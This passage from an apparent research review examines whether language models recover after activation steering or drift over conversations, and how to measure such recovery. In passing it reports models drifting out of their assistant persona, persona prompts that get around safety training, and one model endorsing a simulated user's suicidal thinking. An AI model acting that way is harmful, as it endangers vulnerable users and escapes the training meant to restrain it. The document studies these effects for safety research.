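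A researcher can control for this by recording the normalisation factors in an undisturbed run and reusing them in the disturbed one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applied this control to GPT-2 small while looking for backup components that take over when others are missing. With the control, its accuracy at identifying them rose from 0.941 to 0.983, where 1 is perfect, so normalisation had not created the backups.

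Attention can also undo a push to one token by copying information from the others. As a simplified example, suppose that every token has an honesty reading of 1, and that each layer moves the last token's reading halfway toward that of the earlier tokens. If a push changes the last token's reading to −1, it becomes 0 after one layer, 0.5 after two and 0.75 after three. This recovery comes from the other tokens' readings and not from any tendency toward honesty, so if the push changes every token's reading to −1, the last token's reading stays at −1. This is the feedforward objection again, with the undisturbed tokens in place of the upstream brain area. Pushing every token, or holding the attention layers' outputs constant, would test whether a recovery has this cause.

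*Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025) controlled for normalisation and attention in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus were almost identical in a version of the model without LayerNorm, its normalisation step, and changed little when each attention layer's output was fixed at a constant average. They vanished when the MLP outputs were fixed instead. The plateaus also became flatter with every extra layer between the push and the measurement.

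With these controls, the plateaus are the best evidence so far that something like a basin exists between layers. But the evidence comes from one older model. The LayerNorm-free version started as an ordinary GPT-2 Large, so it may have learned another way to do what LayerNorm did. A basin between layers also acts for only a few dozen steps before the model moves on to the next token.

### Recovery during generation

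Perturbing the activations at one token can affect later tokens, because the model processes them using attention vectors it stored while the perturbation was active. Jaca and colleagues made tiny changes to the vectors of a prompt, then let the model generate text by always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of cases, the perturbed and unperturbed runs first produced identical text, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then one token differed, and the runs separated rapidly. Measurements that stopped just before that token would have wrongly suggested that the model had recovered.

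They also restricted attention to a window of recent tokens. With a very small window, the runs diverged almost at once. With a medium-sized one, they could stay identical indefinitely, because identical new text pushed the disturbed prompt out of the window. With a large window, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs eventually diverged. The apparent stability at medium sizes came from losing access to the disturbed prompt, much like the perfect recovery Shnaidman obtained by deleting the pressure from a conversation's history.

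Guda (2026) reports in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that how soon a push affects the text also depends on its direction. Guda ordered directions by how much activations vary along them, starting from the direction that produces the predicted token. Disturbing the first group changed the text immediately and often changed what task the model seemed to be doing. Disturbing the next group changed the text only several tokens later and didn't change the task. A test of only the next token would have missed the delayed effect.

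#### When the steering continues

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can recover while the disturbance continues. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations, such as how to calculate probabilities. At every generated token, they added a direction for an unrelated topic to the activations at one layer. They set the strength separately for each direction so that a model's first attempt at an answer averaged about 30 points out of 100, compared with 88 to 92 without steering. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored the answers and counted a new attempt whenever a model explicitly restarted, for example with "wait, that's not right".

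Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% of responses the last attempt was better than the first. In one case, steering toward body positions made the model explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then announced a mistake and gave an answer that scored 75. The four smaller models recovered in this way less than 1% of the time. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. These rates leave out responses in which a model drifted back to the subject without announcing it.

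The model seems to restart mostly in reaction to the off-topic text. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the beginnings of off-topic responses. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the same comparison, the steered model corrected itself in 2% to 3% of cases, and about 50% of its corrections succeeded. So the model doesn't need to detect the steering in its activations to restart.

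The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. In 447 episodes, McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the steered model's text was under three conditions. It scored 8.7 with no earlier text to continue, 30.4 after a passage of on-topic text from an unsteered run, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. On-topic context therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal resistance, or simply from the correction being a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text. If the 447 episodes included only corrections that had worked, that would also raise the last score.

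The steering stayed on throughout this experiment, so the experiment doesn't test whether activations return after a perturbation ends. As a constant input, like b in the one-unit network, the steering may have moved the attractors. The original question also stayed in the context, so the model could return to the subject by rereading it. Recovery also depended on the prompt: adding an instruction to stop and get back on track raised the rate of successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether models resist steering toward harmful content or away from honesty.

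### A test for values

None of these experiments pushed a model along a validated value direction, stopped, and then measured its choices much later. Such a test would need a direction v that predicts the model's choices, some pairs of options between which the model has almost no preference, and a system prompt that stays the same throughout.

The researcher could push the activations at every token in a 50-token passage of neutral text, then stop pushing and supply several hundred more neutral tokens. Using the same text in both runs would prevent accidental differences in wording from making them diverge. At several points, the researcher would record |δ| and the value reading, then copy the run and ask the model to make a choice in the copy. In a second version, the model would write its own text after the push, so a changed value could sustain itself through what the model writes.

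The pushes should go both ways along v and also at right angles to it. Some of the right-angle pushes should be in directions in which activations normally vary, such as formality, and others in directions in which they hardly vary, because a model might correct only off-manifold pushes. Random pushes of the same size would show what any disturbance does. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim averaged the differences between 30 randomly chosen pairs of real activations. This is a particularly good control because the resulting direction has no specific meaning but resembles naturally occurring differences.

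Pushes of several sizes are necessary because a small one might stay on a plateau and a very large one might make the text incoherent. The table gives the expected results several hundred tokens after the push ends.

| Push | Point attractor | Line attractor along v | No attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, along v | Value reading returns | Value reading stays at its new level | Value reading fades gradually as the context grows |
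| Small, across v | Distance shrinks quickly | Distance shrinks quickly | Distance fades at roughly the same rate as for pushes along v |
| Random, same size | Distance shrinks quickly | Distance shrinks, except for the small part along v | Distance fades gradually |
| Large, along v | State returns, or settles in another basin | Value reading stays at a level further away | What remains is roughly proportional to the push |

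The effect of a push would fade somewhat even without an attractor. When the researcher supplies the text, the push remains only in the stored attention vectors, and each new token adds undisturbed material to the context. A threshold would be better evidence of an attractor than a gradual return. If pushes up to a certain size had no lasting effect, but slightly larger ones changed the model's choices for the rest of the run, that would suggest a basin with an edge. A threshold is more likely to appear when the model writes its own text. Recomputing the stored vectors from that text would then show whether the change persisted through the vectors or through the words, since the choices would return to normal only in the first case.

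The comparison also needs a stochastic floor, the rate at which two undisturbed runs of the same prompt end in different states through sampling alone. If the model picked one option in 50% of 400 undisturbed runs and 60% of 400 disturbed runs, the difference would be almost three standard errors. If the model's choices disagree with the value reading, the choices should take priority.

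## What changes over a conversation

Each message in an ordinary conversation changes the context, which can shift readings of a model's activations a long way or even reverse their sign, without anyone adding a vector to the activations. Some studies track these shifts in the activations, while others track only the text that models write. Text is easier to collect from commercial models but is less direct evidence of the internal states that attractor analysis examines.

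### Readings that change sign

Lampinen and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They had a language model write yes/no questions and rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was right. They then gave Gemma every question twice, followed once by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation while it processed the answer. This shows how a model represents both answers, including one it would never give. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the questions to predict from the activation whether an answer was factual. They found an ethics direction in the same way, using yes/no questions about ethics.

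To follow a direction through a conversation, they computed a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where φ is the regression's score, a⁺ is the right answer to question q and a⁻ is the wrong one. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −2, the question adds 5. If the scores later become −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means that the direction now ranks wrong answers above right ones.

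In a warm-up test, the user announced that it was "opposite day", and two example questions with false answers followed. Before this exchange, the factuality direction separated right and wrong answers cleanly. After one turn the separation was much weaker, and by the third turn it had reversed. The ethics direction reversed too. Gemma's own accuracy on general factual questions also fell, from 99% to 11.8%.

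The reversal of the ethics direction may not reflect a change in the model's values, because the user had asked for opposite answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that both the ethics and factuality directions tracked the answer the situation called for, which matches the ethical or true answer only when nobody asks for something else. They therefore refitted the factuality direction with opposite-day questions included in the training data, so that it had to work in both situations. Their later experiments use this refitted direction and cover only factuality, so they don't show whether an ethics direction refitted the same way would also reverse.

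The more robust factuality direction still reversed in two less artificial conversations. In one, a model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. Other systems had written both conversations, and the researchers replayed them to Gemma as if it had taken part. The table gives Gemma's accuracy on each kind of question.

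| Questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

Similarly, the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for each conversation's own topic turned negative. Someone who used only general facts to recheck the probe halfway through a conversation would have concluded that it still worked. A check on a value probe therefore needs items close to the conversation's topic.

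The readings can reverse whether or not the model writes its own side of the conversation. When the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, the readings reversed in much the same way. The reversals were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion version.

The effect of steering can also reverse. The researchers fitted another direction to the token just before the answer. With no conversation in the context, steering along this direction pushed Gemma toward answering "yes" to chakra questions. After the chakras conversation, the same steering made Gemma answer "no" more often. In the consciousness conversation, it kept its usual effect throughout. A perturbation experiment that applies one vector at turn 1 and turn 30 may therefore push behaviour in opposite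 directions, and researchers would only discover this by testing the vector's effect again at turn 30.

### Playing a role

Lampinen and colleagues think the readings follow the role the model is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. Gemma's factuality readings swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at a user's request had a much weaker effect, even when the story was about a language model becoming conscious.

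They also added one turn to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user announced an evaluation and the model criticised its earlier replies. The topic's margin moved a long way back toward the right answers but did not become positive. Because the added turn included criticism of the earlier replies, this apparent partial return shows that a correction works, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without one.

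If the role-play explanation is right, the direction represents something like "true according to whoever is speaking". Similarly, readings from Gilg and colleagues' preference direction followed what the current persona liked. A role that changes with every speaker is also unlikely to be a deep basin.

Role-play doesn't always move such readings. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. They compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When a system prompt assigned the role, the model identified itself as the character in every test reply. But a truth probe scored the claims the character would have believed as only slightly more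 true than the others.

An insensitive probe could have produced that result, but this probe's scores did shift in other models. Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data makes a model broadly harmful. In a misaligned Llama, false claims that denied or excused historical atrocities moved 28% of the way from the probe's average for false statements to its average for true ones. In models trained on 300 in-character answers, the characters' false beliefs moved only 5% of the way.

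In one study, system prompts gave a character's identity, era and style. In the other, where conversations reversed Gemma's readings, the model itself had apparently been asserting the disputed claims for several turns. This difference may explain why the results differed, but the studies also used different models, probes and kinds of sentence. Testing both kinds of context on one model with one probe would show whether it does.

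A model can also stay in a role after giving up the beliefs that come with it. Sturgeon and colleagues had a model trained to play a character state one of the character's false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. The model defended these false claims only 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for claims that were true both in the character's time and now. It often retracted a false claim while staying in character, so evidence that a persona persists doesn't show that its beliefs persist too.

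### Drift away from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* follows the persona itself. Its authors had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Each role had five system prompts and each prompt came with the same 240 questions, which made 1,200 answers per role. They discarded the answers in which the model had not taken on the role and averaged the activations over the tokens of the rest. The axis is

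v = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role averages),

using only roles that the model had fully adopted. A high projection on v means that the model is close to its default persona.

Steering the models away from the assistant end of the axis made them more willing to claim to be someone else, and steering them toward it reduced harmful answers to prompts that used a persona to get around safety training. But a model's position on the axis doesn't show what its values are. The roles "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gives more harmful answers.

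In the drift study, three other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each subject. All three target models drifted in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever model played the user, but stayed near the assistant end in coding and writing conversations. Practical requests and technical questions kept the projection high, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience lowered it.

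The authors then tried to prevent drift by limiting the activations. At several layers, and at every token, they applied

h ← h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0),

where v has length 1 and τ is a minimum projection. If τ is 4 and an activation projects at 1, the formula adds 3 along v. If the activation already projects at 6, nothing changes. They set τ to the 25th percentile of projections recorded earlier, which was close to the default assistant's average. With the best settings, harmful answers to the persona prompts fell by nearly 60%, and scores on four tests of ability hardly changed. In one replayed conversation, Llama had originally come to endorse a simulated user's suicidal thinking. With the limit in place, it recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

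This is useful for safety, since keeping the projection high improves behaviour. But the researchers imposed the limit that stops the projection from falling too low, so the result doesn't show that the model would return to a high projection by itself.

### A pull back, or a response to the latest message?

In one conversation in *The Assistant Axis*, the projection seems to return to the assistant's range after leaving it. It fell when the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, then rose again when the user later asked ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with the earlier ones. *The Assistant Axis* calls this evidence of an "Assistant attractor".

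Practical questions raise the projection by themselves, so the apparent return may be only a response to them.

The paper also tested how well each user message, converted to a vector, predicts the projection of the reply. The message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the projection, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the projection had moved since the previous reply. The paper concludes that the projection depends mostly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

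A simple model shows why these two figures can't settle the matter. Let p(t) be the projection of the reply at turn t, and let m(t) be a score for how strongly the user's message calls for an assistant-like reply:

p(t) = a p(t−1) + b m(t) + c + noise.

The number a is the share of the previous position that carries over, b is the effect of the message, and c is a constant lean. If a is 0, the model's position along the axis doesn't depend on its previous position. If a is 0.5, half of any displacement remains after each turn, and the model returns to its usual position over several neutral messages.

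If we take 65% as a typical figure for the position, this model with a = 0 reproduces both 65% and 10% when each message's score correlates at 0.56 with the previous message's score. With a = 0.5, it reproduces both figures when the correlation is 0.75. Both correlations are plausible, because people tend to stay on one subject. A regression on both the message and the previous position would at least estimate a.

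It would be better still to vary the history while keeping the last message the same. If a neutral question gets an equally assistant-like reply after a therapy conversation and after a coding session, the history doesn't matter. If the reply is at first less assistant-like after therapy, and the gap closes over several neutral questions, that would be evidence of a return to assistant-like replies.

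Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with text in *CONTEXTECHO*. They collected 57 real sessions in which people worked with coding agents. At several points in each session, they copied the whole context, asked an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language the model liked best, and then discarded the copy. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length and structure. A judge model then rated from 0 to 3 how closely each answer kept to an assistant's usual reserved tone.

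The conversation history affected the models' scores. For one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had comparable effects. Compressing the context into a summary, which the software did 169 times, also made almost no difference. The models seem to have responded to the kind of text they had been given, whatever its order, which is hard to reconcile with a state moving gradually along a path.

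The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends on the judge. On the full set of sessions, the main judge found an average gap of 0.165 points for Claude Sonnet 5, while other judges disagreed about its sign. The ranking of models was more consistent. Among the newest models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Ding and colleagues stress that they measured tone and not a hidden persona, and a model saying that it likes Python does not show that its values have changed.

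The closest evidence on values specifically comes from Liscio and colleagues. They had a second model play the user and told each side which value to promote, or gave no instruction. After each of ten turns, they reran the transcript through the model without steering and computed one value's reading minus its opposite's, both in standard deviations. The result therefore reflects the transcript's content and excludes any direct effect of a steering vector.

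With no instructions to either side, all three models favoured universalism over power and self-direction over security, averaged over the ten turns. When the user and the assistant had opposite instructions, the side that matched this preference usually won. This doesn't show that the models return to their preferred values after being pushed away, as an attractor would require. The constant c in the equation can produce the same outcome even with a = 0, because it is added to whatever the messages contribute.

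The readings also drifted when nobody was promoting a value. Between the first turn and the last, Qwen3-14B's readings moved 0.97 toward universalism in one set of scenarios and 0.87 away from self-direction in the other. A researcher who promoted a value to this model and compared turn 10 with turn 1 would have attributed this drift to the promotion.

Some of the drift under instruction looks like a return. When the system prompt and the user both promoted power, Llama-3.1-8B moved 1.15 back toward universalism, compared with 0.18 when only the user promoted power. But the system prompt may simply have lost influence as the conversation grew. Deleting the system prompt halfway through would help separate the two explanations. The reading should jump at the next turn if it depended on the system prompt, and change slowly or not at all if it depended on the transcript.

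### Where debates end up

When two models talk to each other, researchers can see where the conversation goes without a human steering it. They usually record the text. For each reply in their 20-turn debates, Ko and Geiping computed 384 numbers that describe what the model wrote and how. But two models with very different activations could produce the same text, and one model could express the same value in very different words.

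In each debate, one side supported a proposal on a topic such as school uniforms or the death penalty, and the other opposed it. The paper's abstract mentions seven models, its model list has ten, and its endpoint scores cover eight. One of the eight, Claude Opus 4.5, debated for only ten turns. Ko and Geiping subtracted each topic's average from the replies to remove the topic's effect. Debates between copies of one model started close together, then moved toward each model's own region, even when neither side had a position to defend.

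To measure how separate the regions were, they divided the average squared distance from a model's endpoints to those of its nearest rival by the model's own spread. The scores ran from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and the paper takes any score above one as a sign of separation. But the score is always above one. If W is the average squared distance of a model's endpoints from their centre μ, the score for model A with nearest rival B works out as

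S = 1 + W(B)/W(A) + |μ_A − μ_B|²/W(A).

Two models with identical centres and equal spreads would score 2. Only the last term measures the distance between the centres. That term contributes 1.09 of Gemini Flash's score of 4.08, and about 0.31 of Nemotron's 1.50.

A silhouette score is more informative. It compares each endpoint's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, and ranges from −1 to 1. Grouping the endpoints by model gave 0.066, and grouping them by topic gave −0.032. The score for models is far too high to be chance, so the models do end up in different regions, but those regions overlap a lot.

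An attractor should also bring together conversations that start apart. Ko and Geiping compared each model's spread across topics at the first turn with its spread at the last. The spread shrank for only three of the eight models (Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5) and grew for the other five.

#### Who moves whom

When different models debated, most moved some way toward the region where their partner usually ended. If s_A and s_B are the endpoints that A and B reach when each debates itself, and m is where A ends when it debates B, the pull on A is

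α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A pull of 0 means that A did not move toward its partner, and a pull of 1 means that A moved all the way to it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest average pull, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67. Haiku's partners also started commenting on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

Chance alone can make α positive. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), but A's debate with itself on one topic happens to end at (0, 5). If A then ends at its usual (0, 0) against B, the formula gives α = 0.2, even though B had no effect on A. An endpoint of (0, −5) would give the same α, so averaging over topics doesn't remove the error. Differences in α between models are safer evidence than the absolute values, as long as the models' endpoints vary by similar amounts from run to run.

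The models also reported their stance on the topic after every turn, on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended toward neutral whichever side they had started on, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 kept an extreme position throughout, but its supporters and opposers came to write in similar ways while still disagreeing. A region of this space can therefore contain opposite stances, so we can infer little about what a model favours from finding that it always ends there.

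### Raw, net and persistent change

The problem with α is more general, since sampling alone makes two runs of the same prompt diverge. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* measured how much this matters. GPT-4o mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps, and partway through, the experimenter inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens. A program then clustered the end states by text similarity.

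At the higher doses, about 67% of runs disturbed by the passage ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt (the raw change). Pairs of undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time (the stochastic floor). Subtracting the floor leaves a net change of about 32 percentage points, less than half the raw change.

Unlike net change, persistent change shows whether the passage moved a run and kept it there. It requires a run to have left its original cluster just after the passage and to still be outside it at the end. The share of runs that showed persistent change depended heavily on how much history the model was given. When the software kept only the most recent 12,000 characters, the share was about 36% after a 400-token passage. With the full history, it was about half after a 400-token passage and between 75% and 80% after a 1,500-token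 passage.

With the shorter history, the inserted passage usually dropped out of the context before the end of the run, so a run may have returned to its earlier state only because the passage was gone. The results come mostly from one small model, so the percentages are less useful than the method.

Shnaidman found that models' factual answers also depended on the conversation history. Deleting only some of the turns in which a user had pressed a wrong answer partly restored the original behaviour. Replacing the history with a neutral summary restored it in 11 of 14 combinations of model and question set.

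Models also recovered with the whole history in place when they received trustworthy evidence for the right answer, and their accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9%. This recovery is a response to new input, as it was with the extra turn in the chakras conversation. An experiment on persistence has to leave such input out, because otherwise it measures how well a model accepts correction.

#### The same measures for activations

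Activation studies need all three measures whenever the model writes its own text. Suppose that a researcher pushes a model along a value direction and compares its value reading with that of an undisturbed run, ignoring the sign of the difference. The averages over many pairs of runs might look like this:

| Average difference in value reading | Just after the push | 20 turns later |
|---|---|---|
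| Disturbed run against undisturbed run (raw) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Undisturbed run against undisturbed run (floor) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Net | 0.9 | 0 |

By turn 20, ordinary sampling alone would have produced a difference as large as the raw figure, so the raw figure isn't evidence that half of the push survived. This sampling floor grows as conversations diverge, so it has to come from the same turn as the raw figure. Subtracting the early floor of 0.1 from the raw figure at turn 20 would leave a false net change of 0.4.

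Ignoring the sign can hide a lasting shift, though. If the differences between undisturbed runs follow a bell curve, a lasting shift of 0.2 would raise the average at turn 20 only from 0.5 to about 0.53, and the researcher would probably miss it. If the researcher keeps the sign, random differences cancel out. With 400 pairs of runs, the average signed difference would then have a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.2 would be obvious. But a push that sends half the runs up and half down would not show up in the signed average, so both averages are worth reporting.

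Persistent change has to be counted run by run, because an average net shift of 0.2 could mean that every run moved by 0.2 or that one run in five moved by 1 and stayed there. A basin with an edge would produce the second pattern. One way to count is to find the range that contains 95% of the differences between undisturbed runs at each turn. A run counts as persistently changed if its reading leaves that range just after the push and is still outside it, on the same side, at the end. A few undisturbed runs will also meet this condition, and their rate is the baseline for persistence.

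Replaying a fixed transcript, as Lampinen and colleagues did, avoids the need for a floor. Whether the text is replayed or live, the researcher has to check that the direction still predicts the model's choices at the final turn. If the direction's meaning has reversed by then, as the factuality direction's did on chakra questions, a reading that returned to its starting value would mean the model's choices have changed.
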